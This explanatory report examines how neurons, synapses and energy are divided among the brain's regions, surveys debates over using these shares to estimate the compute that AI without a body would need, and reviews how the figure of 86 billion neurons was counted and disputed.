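# How the brain's neurons and energy are divided between motor, sensory and associative regions, and what this implies for AI compute

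## The parts of the brain and the ways to measure their share

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. About 80% of them are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) estimates that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the large upper brain, has 82% of the mass but only 19% of the neurons.

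The share of the brain devoted to movement depends on what one counts. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons but makes up only about a tenth of its weight. Using either figure as the share for movement leaves out the parts of the cortex that also command the muscles, and assumes that the cerebellum does nothing else.

The choice matters for artificial intelligence because researchers use the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match human performance. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines the main methods. Such estimates usually cover the whole brain. An AI system that writes software doesn't have limbs to control, so if most of the brain were devoted to controlling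 limbs, the system might need much less computing power than these estimates suggest.

### The main regions

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat. Above it sits the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the upper brain, help select which actions to start and which to hold back. These regions and some smaller structures make up the part of the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum, with roughly 8% of the brain's mass and 1% of its neurons. A region with few neurons can still be essential, since damage to the brainstem can kill.

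The cerebellum adjusts the timing and precision of movements, and researchers disagree about how much it also contributes to thought. It has a huge number of neurons, nearly all of them granule cells, which are tiny and have very few inputs each. The review *Cerebellar development after preterm birth* describes how granule cells send excitatory signals to Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Purkinje cells are far fewer but large, and each has a very large number of inputs.

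The cerebral cortex handles perception, language, memory, planning and voluntary movement. Its areas fall into three groups. Sensory cortex consists of areas devoted mainly to one sense, such as vision, hearing or touch. Motor cortex plans movements and sends commands to the muscles. Association cortex is the rest of the cortex, and it is active in language, memory, planning and reasoning.

Signals pass through these areas in stages. Primary sensory areas, the first in the cortex to receive input from the thalamus, respond to simple features such as an edge or a tone, and areas further along respond to complex combinations such as whole objects. According to *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia*, a paper on how cortical organisation bears on hallucinations, vision, hearing and touch stay separate for several stages and first converge in heteromodal association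 cortex. There, neighbouring neurons may respond to different senses, and some neurons respond to more than one. Motor areas form a similar hierarchy, in which primary motor cortex represents simple actions and higher areas represent more complex movements. The areas for planning and sequencing merge gradually into the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

The percentages assigned to the three groups depend on how the groups are defined and where the boundaries between them are drawn. Anatomists use the term "unimodal association cortex" for later-stage areas that still serve a single sense. Under the definitions used here, those areas are sensory cortex, but an author who classes them as association cortex will report a much larger associative share from the same brain. The cortex also has no sharp internal borders, so where to divide it is partly a matter of convention. *The perioperative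 sensory–cognitive interface*, a review of brain-imaging work, describes a gradient that runs from visual and bodily sensory-motor regions, through attention and control networks, to regions that combine information over longer times and wider contexts.

### Neurons, synapses and firing

A neuron has a cell body, branches that receive signals (dendrites) and a long fibre that sends them (the axon). Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down the axon. At the axon's end the spike reaches synapses, the connections to other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, which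 is thought to be a large part of how brains learn.

Estimates collected by Carlsmith put the average neuron at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and the whole brain at 10^14 to 10^15. Carlsmith settles on an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each neuron, mainly because the brain's energy supply could not support much more. Many older calculations assumed higher rates, and some used 100 spikes per second.

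### Four measures of a region's share

Counting neurons is the most obvious way to measure a region's size, but the count can stand for computation only if neurons in every region do roughly equal amounts of it. That seems unlikely, because granule cells in the cerebellum have so few inputs to combine. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. If every neuron did the same amount of computation, this elephant's brain would do three times as much as the average human's, which is also hard to believe. The paper suggests that the extra neurons may be related to the elephant's specialised senses and movements.

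Most compute estimates are based on the signals passed at synapses, so counting synapses comes closer to measuring compute than counting cells does. But a synapse passes on a signal only when a spike reaches it, so a region's signalling depends on its number of synapses multiplied by how often spikes arrive at them. A region with 10% of the synapses does 10% of the signalling only if its neurons fire at about the average rate. Synapses are also much harder to count than cells, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death.

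Surface area and volume are the easiest figures to get, since a scanner can measure them in a living person. They don't reliably track computation, because the amount of working machinery in each square or cubic centimetre varies, even within the cortex. *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality* describes a gradual change from primary sensory areas, which have six distinct layers and densely packed small neurons, to areas with four or fewer layers and a lower density. Cortical area therefore tends to understate the share of neurons in primary sensory cortex.

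The mismatch between the cortex's share of brain mass and its share of neurons is worse across species. Herculano-Houzel reports that the cortex makes up 42% of brain mass in the mouse and 82% in humans, but its share of the brain's neurons stays between 13% and 28% in 15 of the 18 species studied and shows no correlation with its relative size. The choice of measure has reversed conclusions before. Some researchers argued that the cortex and cerebellum evolved separately, because the cortex's relative size grew with no matching change in the cerebellum's. Others analysed absolute volumes in the same dataset and concluded that the two had evolved together.

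The remaining measure is energy use, which researchers estimate by tracking how much glucose or oxygen a region takes up in a living brain. Unlike the other measures, this has the advantage of reflecting activity as well as anatomy. But a region's share of energy equals its share of computation only if every region does the same amount of computation per unit of energy, and the energy used for upkeep is either small or evenly spread. Energy figures may also cover different tissue from the other measures. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, which compares energy use with neuron counts across species, takes its glucose figures for the cortex from grey matter only (the tissue that holds the cell bodies) and averages them over six to eight areas. Those figures are not directly comparable with a share of total brain mass.

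Carlsmith gives energy some weight as a guide because it would be surprising if the part of a computer that did 99% of the processing used less than half the power. But none of these quantities measures computation directly. In another of Carlsmith's examples, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one operation.

### From brain to FLOP/s

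The usual unit for a computer's speed in this debate is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One such operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s are an incomplete measure because a computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough way to move data, and those are often the bottleneck.

Run-time compute is the computation used to run a trained AI system, and training compute is the total used to train it. For example, ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Comparisons with a working brain are most relevant to run-time compute.

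This report uses "brain-equivalent compute" to mean the FLOP/s judged enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Less might also be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

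Two methods of reaching such numbers depend on the brain's parts. The mechanistic method adds up what it would cost to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Leaving aside learning, for which Carlsmith budgets no more than the same range again, the sum has this form:

$$C \approx S \times r \times c_s + N \times c_n$$

Here $S$ is the number of synapses, $r$ is the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, and $c_s$ is the number of operations needed per spike. $N$ is the number of neurons, and $c_n$ is the FLOP/s needed to work out when one neuron fires. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike, the synapse term is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons (Carlsmith rounds up) at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, the neuron term covers the same range.

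Excluding a region from this estimate means subtracting its share of each term, and the two shares can differ. Leaving out the cerebellum removes about 80% of the neuron term if every neuron takes the same amount of compute to model. It reduces the synapse term only by the cerebellum's share of spikes arriving at synapses, which may be much smaller. The total reduction therefore depends on which term dominates, which in turn depends on how complicated one thinks a single neuron is.

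The functional method starts from an AI system that already does the job of some part of the brain and scales up. If the system runs on $C_{AI}$ FLOP/s and the part makes up a fraction $f$ of the brain, then

$$C \approx \frac{C_{AI}}{f}$$

The estimate now divides by the share $f$, so halving $f$ doubles the result. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, shows how much a share can depend on the measure used. In Carlsmith's comparison, the whole brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina by neurons, about 4,000 times by energy use, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times by synapses. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for using mass and volume instead, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the requirements of brain emulation, objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for their volumes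 to be comparable, and preferred neurons.

Dividing an AI system's compute by a brain part's share also assumes that the part has one job and that the system does all of it. But in recordings from mice, the animals' own movements predict activity in the primary visual cortex, and the same neurons represent both what the mouse sees and what it is doing. A model that labels photographs replaces an unknown fraction of such an area, so the divisor should be that fraction's share of the brain.

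### What counts as cognitive work

Cognitive work here means work that a person can do through a computer, with no body to control, such as programming, legal drafting, data analysis and most of mathematics. It excludes repairing a boiler or performing surgery by hand. Carlsmith doesn't define "cognitive" but gives three sample tasks: solving a software problem from a written description within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and answering the Putnam mathematics competition problems within six hours.

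All three begin with reading. A human reader needs the visual cortex to recognise the letters and language areas to understand them, and the *Nature* paper will also have graphs and micrographs. An AI system that receives text as character codes doesn't have to recognise letters, but it still needs vision for a chart, a screenshot or a scanned contract. People who work through a computer also join calls, which require hearing. The definition removes the control of muscles, posture and balance, and with it most of the need for touch and for the sense of where one's limbs are. The work still requires vision, hearing and language.

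## Three views on how much of the brain to count

Writers disagree about how much of the brain to count when estimating how much compute an AI system could save by having no body. Some would count only the parts that thinking seems to use. Others count the whole brain, either because they doubt that thinking can be separated from sensing and moving or because they consider a figure for the whole safer. A third group thinks the brain is a poor guide to what AI systems need, whichever parts are counted.

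### Counting only part

Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of reasoning as a small part of what the brain does. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes it in full in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* before disputing it. Moravec argued that a billion years of experience of surviving had gone into the brain's large sensory and motor regions, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He argued that it feels hard because people have not yet mastered it, while seeing and walking feel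 easy because everyone is superb at them. Elsewhere in his book, he suggested that the old regions might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part of the mind.

Arithmetic fits this picture. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can calculate only by concentrating hard enough to calm the water, and it is much easier to do without the pool and use an abacus.

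Taken literally, the millionfold ratio would put conscious thought at about 10^9 FLOP/s in a brain that runs at 10^15. A cheap phone can do more than that, and no AI system reasons like a person on so little. Moravec did not expect one to. He wrote that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, who helped found AI research, had made a giant mistake in hoping to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human intuition was unconscious and needed a great deal of computing power. His passage about the veneer also says that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. So although people usually cite him for the idea that reasoning is a thin layer, he would probably have counted most of what lies under it. His own estimate, scaled up from the retina, was for the whole brain.

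A more recent argument for a small budget comes from chess. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that people once thought chess drew on all of their intelligence, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat them at it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who quotes the remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), finds the comparison plausible. He guesses that superhuman chess takes a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He suggested that a mind designed for science might outdo people at it even if it were no more sophisticated than a crow's. This argument supports a smaller brain but doesn't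 identify any region to leave out, and a crow's brain also handles vision and flight.

The cerebellum is the only specific region that anyone has proposed leaving out. Carlsmith credits the suggestion to Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs Anthropic, and who meant it only for certain types of task. The idea is attractive because the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, and a very few people live without one, some reportedly with little or no loss of intelligence. If compute were proportional to neuron count, leaving out the cerebellum would cut the estimate to a fifth.

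Byrnes adds another reason, based on his view that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals between neurons. Electronic signals are far faster, so a computer might not need the workaround even if the cerebellum does contribute to human thought. His argument is therefore harder to refute with brain scans or patient studies, but it depends on a contested theory of what the cerebellum is for.

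### Counting the whole brain

Carlsmith discusses Amodei's suggestion under the heading "Do we need the whole brain?" and first grants that some tasks don't need all of it. He mentions people without a cerebellum and patients who had a hemispherectomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that removes or disconnects half of the upper brain. Pulsifer and colleagues studied 71 such patients and found that IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 they compared before and after surgery. Those patients were already very ill, so the half they lost may not have been contributing much.

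Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that the estimate can fall by 80%, because the cerebellum's share of the brain is much smaller by measures other than neuron count. He infers that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy, since cerebellar cortex appears to use less energy per gram than cerebral cortex. Its share of the synapses may also be modest, and synapses account for most of the compute in many versions of his estimate.

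Carlsmith's main objection to leaving out the cerebellum is that he wants a figure that covers everything the brain can do. He expects some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, to depend heavily on the cerebellum. But he also says that many tasks important to AI developers, such as language processing and scientific reasoning, may not need the whole brain. His objection doesn't apply if the question is only about cognitive work, since that excludes neurosurgery.

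He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had kept large parts of the brain that used a lot of energy but were unnecessary. This is good evidence that the cerebellum is useful, but not that it helps with thinking. Moving well helps an animal survive, so natural selection would preserve a region that only improved movement.

Finally, he notes that even an 80% cut would only divide the estimate by five, which is small next to the ten-thousandfold range he gives for the whole brain. That is a reason not to worry much about which parts to count, even if the cerebellum turns out to be useless for thought.

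Narayanan has a more basic objection to subtracting any part of the brain. He accepts that reasoning is recent, but speculates that it builds on what animal brains had learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without that foundation. If so, subtracting the sensory and motor regions would remove much of what reasoning depends on.

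His criticism of the paradox itself is firmer. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that AI researchers notice only some kinds of task. Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, but nobody remarks on them. Researchers also spend little time on problems that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so tasks that are hard for one seem to be easy for the other. If he is right, the paradox is weak evidence that reasoning takes little compute.

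He also cites the history of AI. Moravec had been impressed by STRIPS, a 1970s program that manipulated symbols to plan tasks such as stacking blocks. Such programs worked in narrow settings with fixed rules but failed elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Their failure is evidence against the idea that symbolic programs had shown reasoning to be easy. The argument applies less to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions drafted with the help of such models, Gwern (2026) notes that they write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent.

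Byrnes treats the whole brain's compute as an upper limit on what reasoning requires. A computer with enough compute to do everything a brain does would have enough for reasoning, if somebody knew how to program it. Subtracting a region could lower the limit, but if that region turned out to matter, the result would no longer be an upper limit. He thinks that leaving out irrelevant processing, such as the sense of smell, would probably reduce the estimate by a factor of about two.

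Byrnes gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, allowing one operation for each of up to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second. He thinks the true requirement is lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program that used the brain's principles directly would not have to imitate neurons, and because evolution has had very little time to adapt the brain to science. One high-end gaming graphics card could already do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2023, and Byrnes gave a 75% chance that such a machine would be enough for human-level AI at human speed, assuming people had already discovered how to build such AI and had spent a few years making it efficient. He mainly worries that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with vastly more compute.

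### What Cotra's forecast adjusts for

The most influential brain-based forecast of AI counted the whole brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her central figures were 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" for the AI model. The research group Epoch AI, in its summary of the report, explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For a model that works at human speed, the two units are the same.

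The model therefore gets ten times the brain's compute. The report puts this down to how sophisticated AI designs seemed to be in 2020. Cotra broke the figure down further in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). A transformative model would not have to be quite as powerful as a brain or do quite as many things, which might save a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which costs about a factor of 100:

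$$10^{15} \times \frac{1}{10} \times 100 = 10^{16}$$

Neither explanation mentions vision or motor control. The reduction is for lower general capability, and Cotra doesn't divide it among abilities. But it is larger than the reduction from excluding the cerebellum would be, even measured by neuron count, so anyone who also subtracts the cerebellum from Cotra's figure risks making the same deduction twice.

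It also isn't clear that the model was meant to have no body. In the interview, Cotra's benchmark is a virtual worker who can do what people do remotely. But the report includes tying knots, painting and folding in factories among the jobs that neural networks could probably take over, and it uses fighter pilots' reaction times as one guide to how fast the model must run. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra also suggests that halving the compute needed for training might take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. That passage is about the speed of algorithmic progress and doesn't change the size of the model.

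### Doubts about starting from the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it is a mistake to use the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI will need. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his objection through imaginary conversations with Moravec and later forecasters, including Cotra's employer. He argues that the compute required depends on how much the builders know and falls as they learn more. The brain shows only how much evolution needed using its own methods. Forecasters would also need to know how the requirement changes with knowledge, which he thinks nobody knows.

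Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation the brain does is no better a guide to when AI will arrive than the power it uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy in different ways. He says they also use computation in different ways, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about it. The same objection applies to estimates for part of the brain, such as a fifth of it.

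He is confident that AI could in principle match a mind with less compute than the brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so any task the brain completes in a fraction of a second can have no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and it can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn. A slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a long chain of steps. Word processing would not be a hard problem just because a word processor running at 100 steps a second might need a billion processors.

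This advantage presumably varies by task. A fast chip should gain most on long calculations and proofs, because many of their steps depend on earlier ones. Vision divides more easily into parts that a brain can process at the same time. If that is right, the brain's compute is a larger overestimate of what a machine needs for some kinds of thinking than for vision.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered that Cotra's report doesn't need brains and AI to work alike. In Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, the brain helps set a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive. If developers can afford one very expensive way to build it, they will probably use that way or find a cheaper one. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power for computing, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about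 an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks compute is a better measure and meets the first two conditions. He also finds it easier to believe that scientists can match the brain's efficiency with computation than its efficiency with energy.

A commenter on the reply argued that evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that we can infer little about one from the resources the other uses. Karnofsky replied that a difference between two processes doesn't refute a guess that the second will need no more resources than the first. Yudkowsky objected to the soft limit for a separate reason: the resource-heavy route might not work at any size. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond that model's level.

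Alexander finds that the relationship between compute and performance has mostly held so far, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected. Cotra's dates were still much too late, mainly because better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, when Cotra had expected a gain of roughly 30%. This supports Karnofsky's view that a limit is useful. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the compute needed to train a model to a given standard fell quickly as researchers learned more, while the brain stayed the same.

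Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, takes a milder position in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil thinks comparisons with the brain are useful, but that the brain is much better designed for some jobs than for others. Evolution should have refined a skill most if it is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit when the rest of the species was bad at it.

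Evolution could not have specified these skills connection by connection, because the genome is too small. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Describing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but the rest has to come from experience. On this account, evolution improved the design of a learning system, most of all for old and valuable skills.

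Erdil then argues that leading AI systems already use at least as much compute as a brain and far more data, so they would be superhuman at everything if their algorithms were equally good. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for some jobs, but not for all, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them. He calls the picture speculative and admits a gap in it, since if evolution had found the best possible design for a skill early on, all the time since would have made no difference.

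He doesn't apply the argument to shares of the brain, but it has a direct consequence for them. Suppose the brain does $C_{brain}$ operations a second and spends a fraction $f_i$ of them on job $i$. If an AI system needs $k_i$ operations for each one that the brain uses on that job, its total is

$$C_{AI} \approx C_{brain} \times (f_1 k_1 + f_2 k_2 + \dots)$$

Counting only part of the brain drops some of the terms but leaves the values of $k$ unknown, and those values can matter far more than the fractions. Suppose a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and half of that goes to reasoning. An AI system as efficient as the brain would need 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for reasoning. A system 100 times less efficient would need 5 × 10^16, and one 100 times more efficient would need 5 × 10^12. The estimate varies by a factor of 10,000 across this range of efficiencies, but only by a factor of two depending on whether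 we count half the brain or all of it.

Erdil's argument suggests that $k$ is highest for perception and movement. If $k$ were 100 for those jobs and 1 for reasoning, leaving out the half of the brain that does those jobs would save 99% of the AI system's compute. Although his argument undermines brain shares as a measure, it favours the view that AI without a body will need little compute. He predicted in 2024 that AI would take over mathematics, research and programming before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons, and the uneven abilities that Gwern describes match that order. This match only modestly supports his argument, because text and code are also much easier to collect as training data than records of skilled movement.

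### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute over the cerebellum is about which measure tracks computation, and even an accurate count of working parts can give a wrong estimate. Carlsmith applies this method to the V100, a computer chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. If counting neurons overestimated every brain region's computation by the same factor, each region's share would still be correct. But groups of neurons often duplicate one another's signals, and Wärnberg and Kumar found that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If some regions have more duplication than others, counting neurons gives those regions too large a share.

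A brain region could do little computation and still be necessary, so whether people need the cerebellum to think is a separate question from how much it computes. Evidence that people think normally without a cerebellum would directly support Amodei's suggestion, and evidence that they don't would count against it. But if Byrnes is right that the cerebellum makes up for slow neurons, a machine could leave it out even if people need it.

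A mind might need a body to learn, or it might need its sensory and motor regions each time it thinks. Only the second need would add to run-time compute. Gwern asks whether the success of AI without a body refutes Moravec's belief that intelligence needs one. That success does show that a system can learn to reason without moving anything. But language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and they may have developed their own mechanisms for dealing with objects and space in training. If so, the compute they use already includes some of the foundation that Narayanan has in mind.

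The values of $k$ depend on how much compute AI systems use for each task. Yudkowsky has guessed that a superintelligence could run a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. Byrnes mentions an objection that concerns only sight. Processing live video takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage.

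Byrnes also makes a rough comparison for language. Running GPT-3 forwards and then backwards once, as in training, takes about 3 × 10^11 operations. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does similar work, that the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations, ten times as many as the GPT-3 run. The comparison relies on a loose analogy between one run of the network and one thought. It also depends on the share of the cortex. If the right share were a twentieth, a thought would take only five times as many operations as the GPT-3 run.

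## Where the neurons and synapses are

Most current figures for the brain's division of neurons come from one study of four men. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, counted the cells in each man's brain and found 80% of the neurons in the cerebellum. That share has held up well, though the study's famous total of 86 billion neurons is much less certain. The cerebellum has a far smaller share of the brain's synapses, about 5% by a rough calculation.

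### How to count the cells

The standard way to count brain cells is stereology. A researcher picks thin slices of tissue at regular intervals, counts the cells inside small virtual boxes within each slice, and divides the count by the fraction of the tissue inside the boxes to get a total. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* describes how early versions of the method could count a cell twice if its nucleus lay partly in one slice and partly in the next. Modern stereology avoids this by counting cells that touch three of each box's faces and excluding cells that touch the other three.

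Estimates of neuron numbers can be based on very small samples. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report a count for the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, in four Danish people. In one person, they counted 325 neurons and estimated a total of 17 billion, so each counted neuron represented about 52 million. Extrapolating from a small sample can work well in a single region, but neuron density varies enormously across the brain. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*, argues that a whole-brain count would require either very sophisticated sampling or dividing the brain into hundreds of structures, each with an even density.

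The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, gets around uneven density by destroying the tissue's structure. Azevedo and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They preserved each brain with formaldehyde and cut it into the cerebellum, the cerebral cortex and the rest.
2. They ground up each part in detergent, which dissolves the outer membranes of cells but leaves the nuclei whole. They took each nucleus to represent one cell.
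3. They shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly through it.
4. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and multiplied the number per millilitre by the total volume. This gave the number of cells of all kinds.
5. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of glia, the brain's support cells. They checked at least 500 nuclei to find what fraction carried the protein, and multiplied the total by that fraction.

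The cerebellum contained an average of 85 billion cells, of which 69 billion (81%) were neurons.

*Total Number Is Important*, which defends stereology, objects that grinding destroys all information about how the cells were arranged. It adds that researchers have to cut out a region accurately before they grind it, which rules out very small regions and single layers of cortex. The method also doesn't count some types of neuron as neurons, including Purkinje cells, because they don't carry NeuN. Missing the brain's roughly 28 million Purkinje cells changes the neuron count by less than 0.1%, but they matter much more for the number of synapses.

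### The four men

The men were 50, 51, 54 and 71 years old when they died, and none had shown signs of mental decline. Azevedo and colleagues report these averages, where the ± figures are standard deviations and show how much the four brains differed from one another:

| Region | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, including the white matter under it | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 ± 2.2 billion | 19% |
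| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 ± 6.7 billion | 80% |
| Rest of the brain | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% |
| Whole brain | 1,509 g | 100% | 86.1 ± 8.1 billion | 100% |

A gram of cerebellum therefore has about 450 million neurons, and a gram of cortex about 13 million. Part of the difference comes from white matter, which is mostly long fibres and has few neurons. It makes up about half of the cortex's mass in the table. If the cortex's white matter is excluded, the cerebellum still has about 17 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex.

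The figure for the rest of the brain is too low, because some neurons in the brainstem don't carry NeuN and because the team left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The neurons without NeuN can't change the cerebellum's share much, since the measured parts of this region had only 8.4 billion cells of any kind. Even if all of them were neurons, the cerebellum would still have 74% of the brain's neurons.

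The count replaced a figure of 100 billion that textbooks had given for years without a known source. When Herculano-Houzel and Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, most thought the number was well established, but none could name a study that had measured it.

Earlier studies had, however, counted neurons in single regions. Lange estimated 70 billion in the cerebellum in 1975, and Andersen and colleagues estimated 101 billion in 1992. Pelvig and colleagues estimated 21 to 26 billion in the cortex in 2008. Adding the 1992 and 2008 figures gives more than 120 billion for the brain. In 1988, Williams and Herrup had used older figures, including Lange's, to reach about 85 billion, almost exactly the total that the fractionator later produced.

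Although these totals differ by about 40 billion, the cerebellum's share changes little. It is 80% to 83% in the figures from Andersen and Pelvig. The most lopsided combinations of the published numbers give 73% (Lange's cerebellum count with Pelvig's largest cortex count) and 86% (Andersen's cerebellum count with Azevedo's cortex count).

### Doubts about 86 billion

Alain Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks that the evidence doesn't justify the figure of 86 billion. The 2009 paper gives only the average, the standard deviation, the smallest value and the largest. With four brains, this is enough to work out the other two values, so Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recovered all four: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated how far the average of so small a sample might be from the average for all men. If neuron counts follow a bell curve, the 95%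 confidence interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 86.1 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 86 \pm 13 \text{ billion}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the sample's average, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of brains. The multiplier $t$ is large because four brains also give an imprecise estimate of how much brains vary. The true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons.

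In the only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, Lent's group applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion. The confidence interval for their average runs from about 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the one for the men.

The women's brains were lighter, and Goriely calculates that scaling up their average neuron count in proportion to weight would raise it to about 79 billion. But weight didn't predict neuron count among the women. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, about as many as any of the others. Goriely also considers sex, age and unnoticed differences between the two research groups' methods, and finds no clear explanation.

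Two neuroscientists replied in the same journal, *Brain*. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stands by the figure, stresses the difficulty of studying human brains after death, and recommends using such estimates cautiously. According to a blog post about the exchange, Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld answered that no two brains are alike and nobody should expect exactly 86 billion neurons in each, but that rough averages and ranges are still useful.

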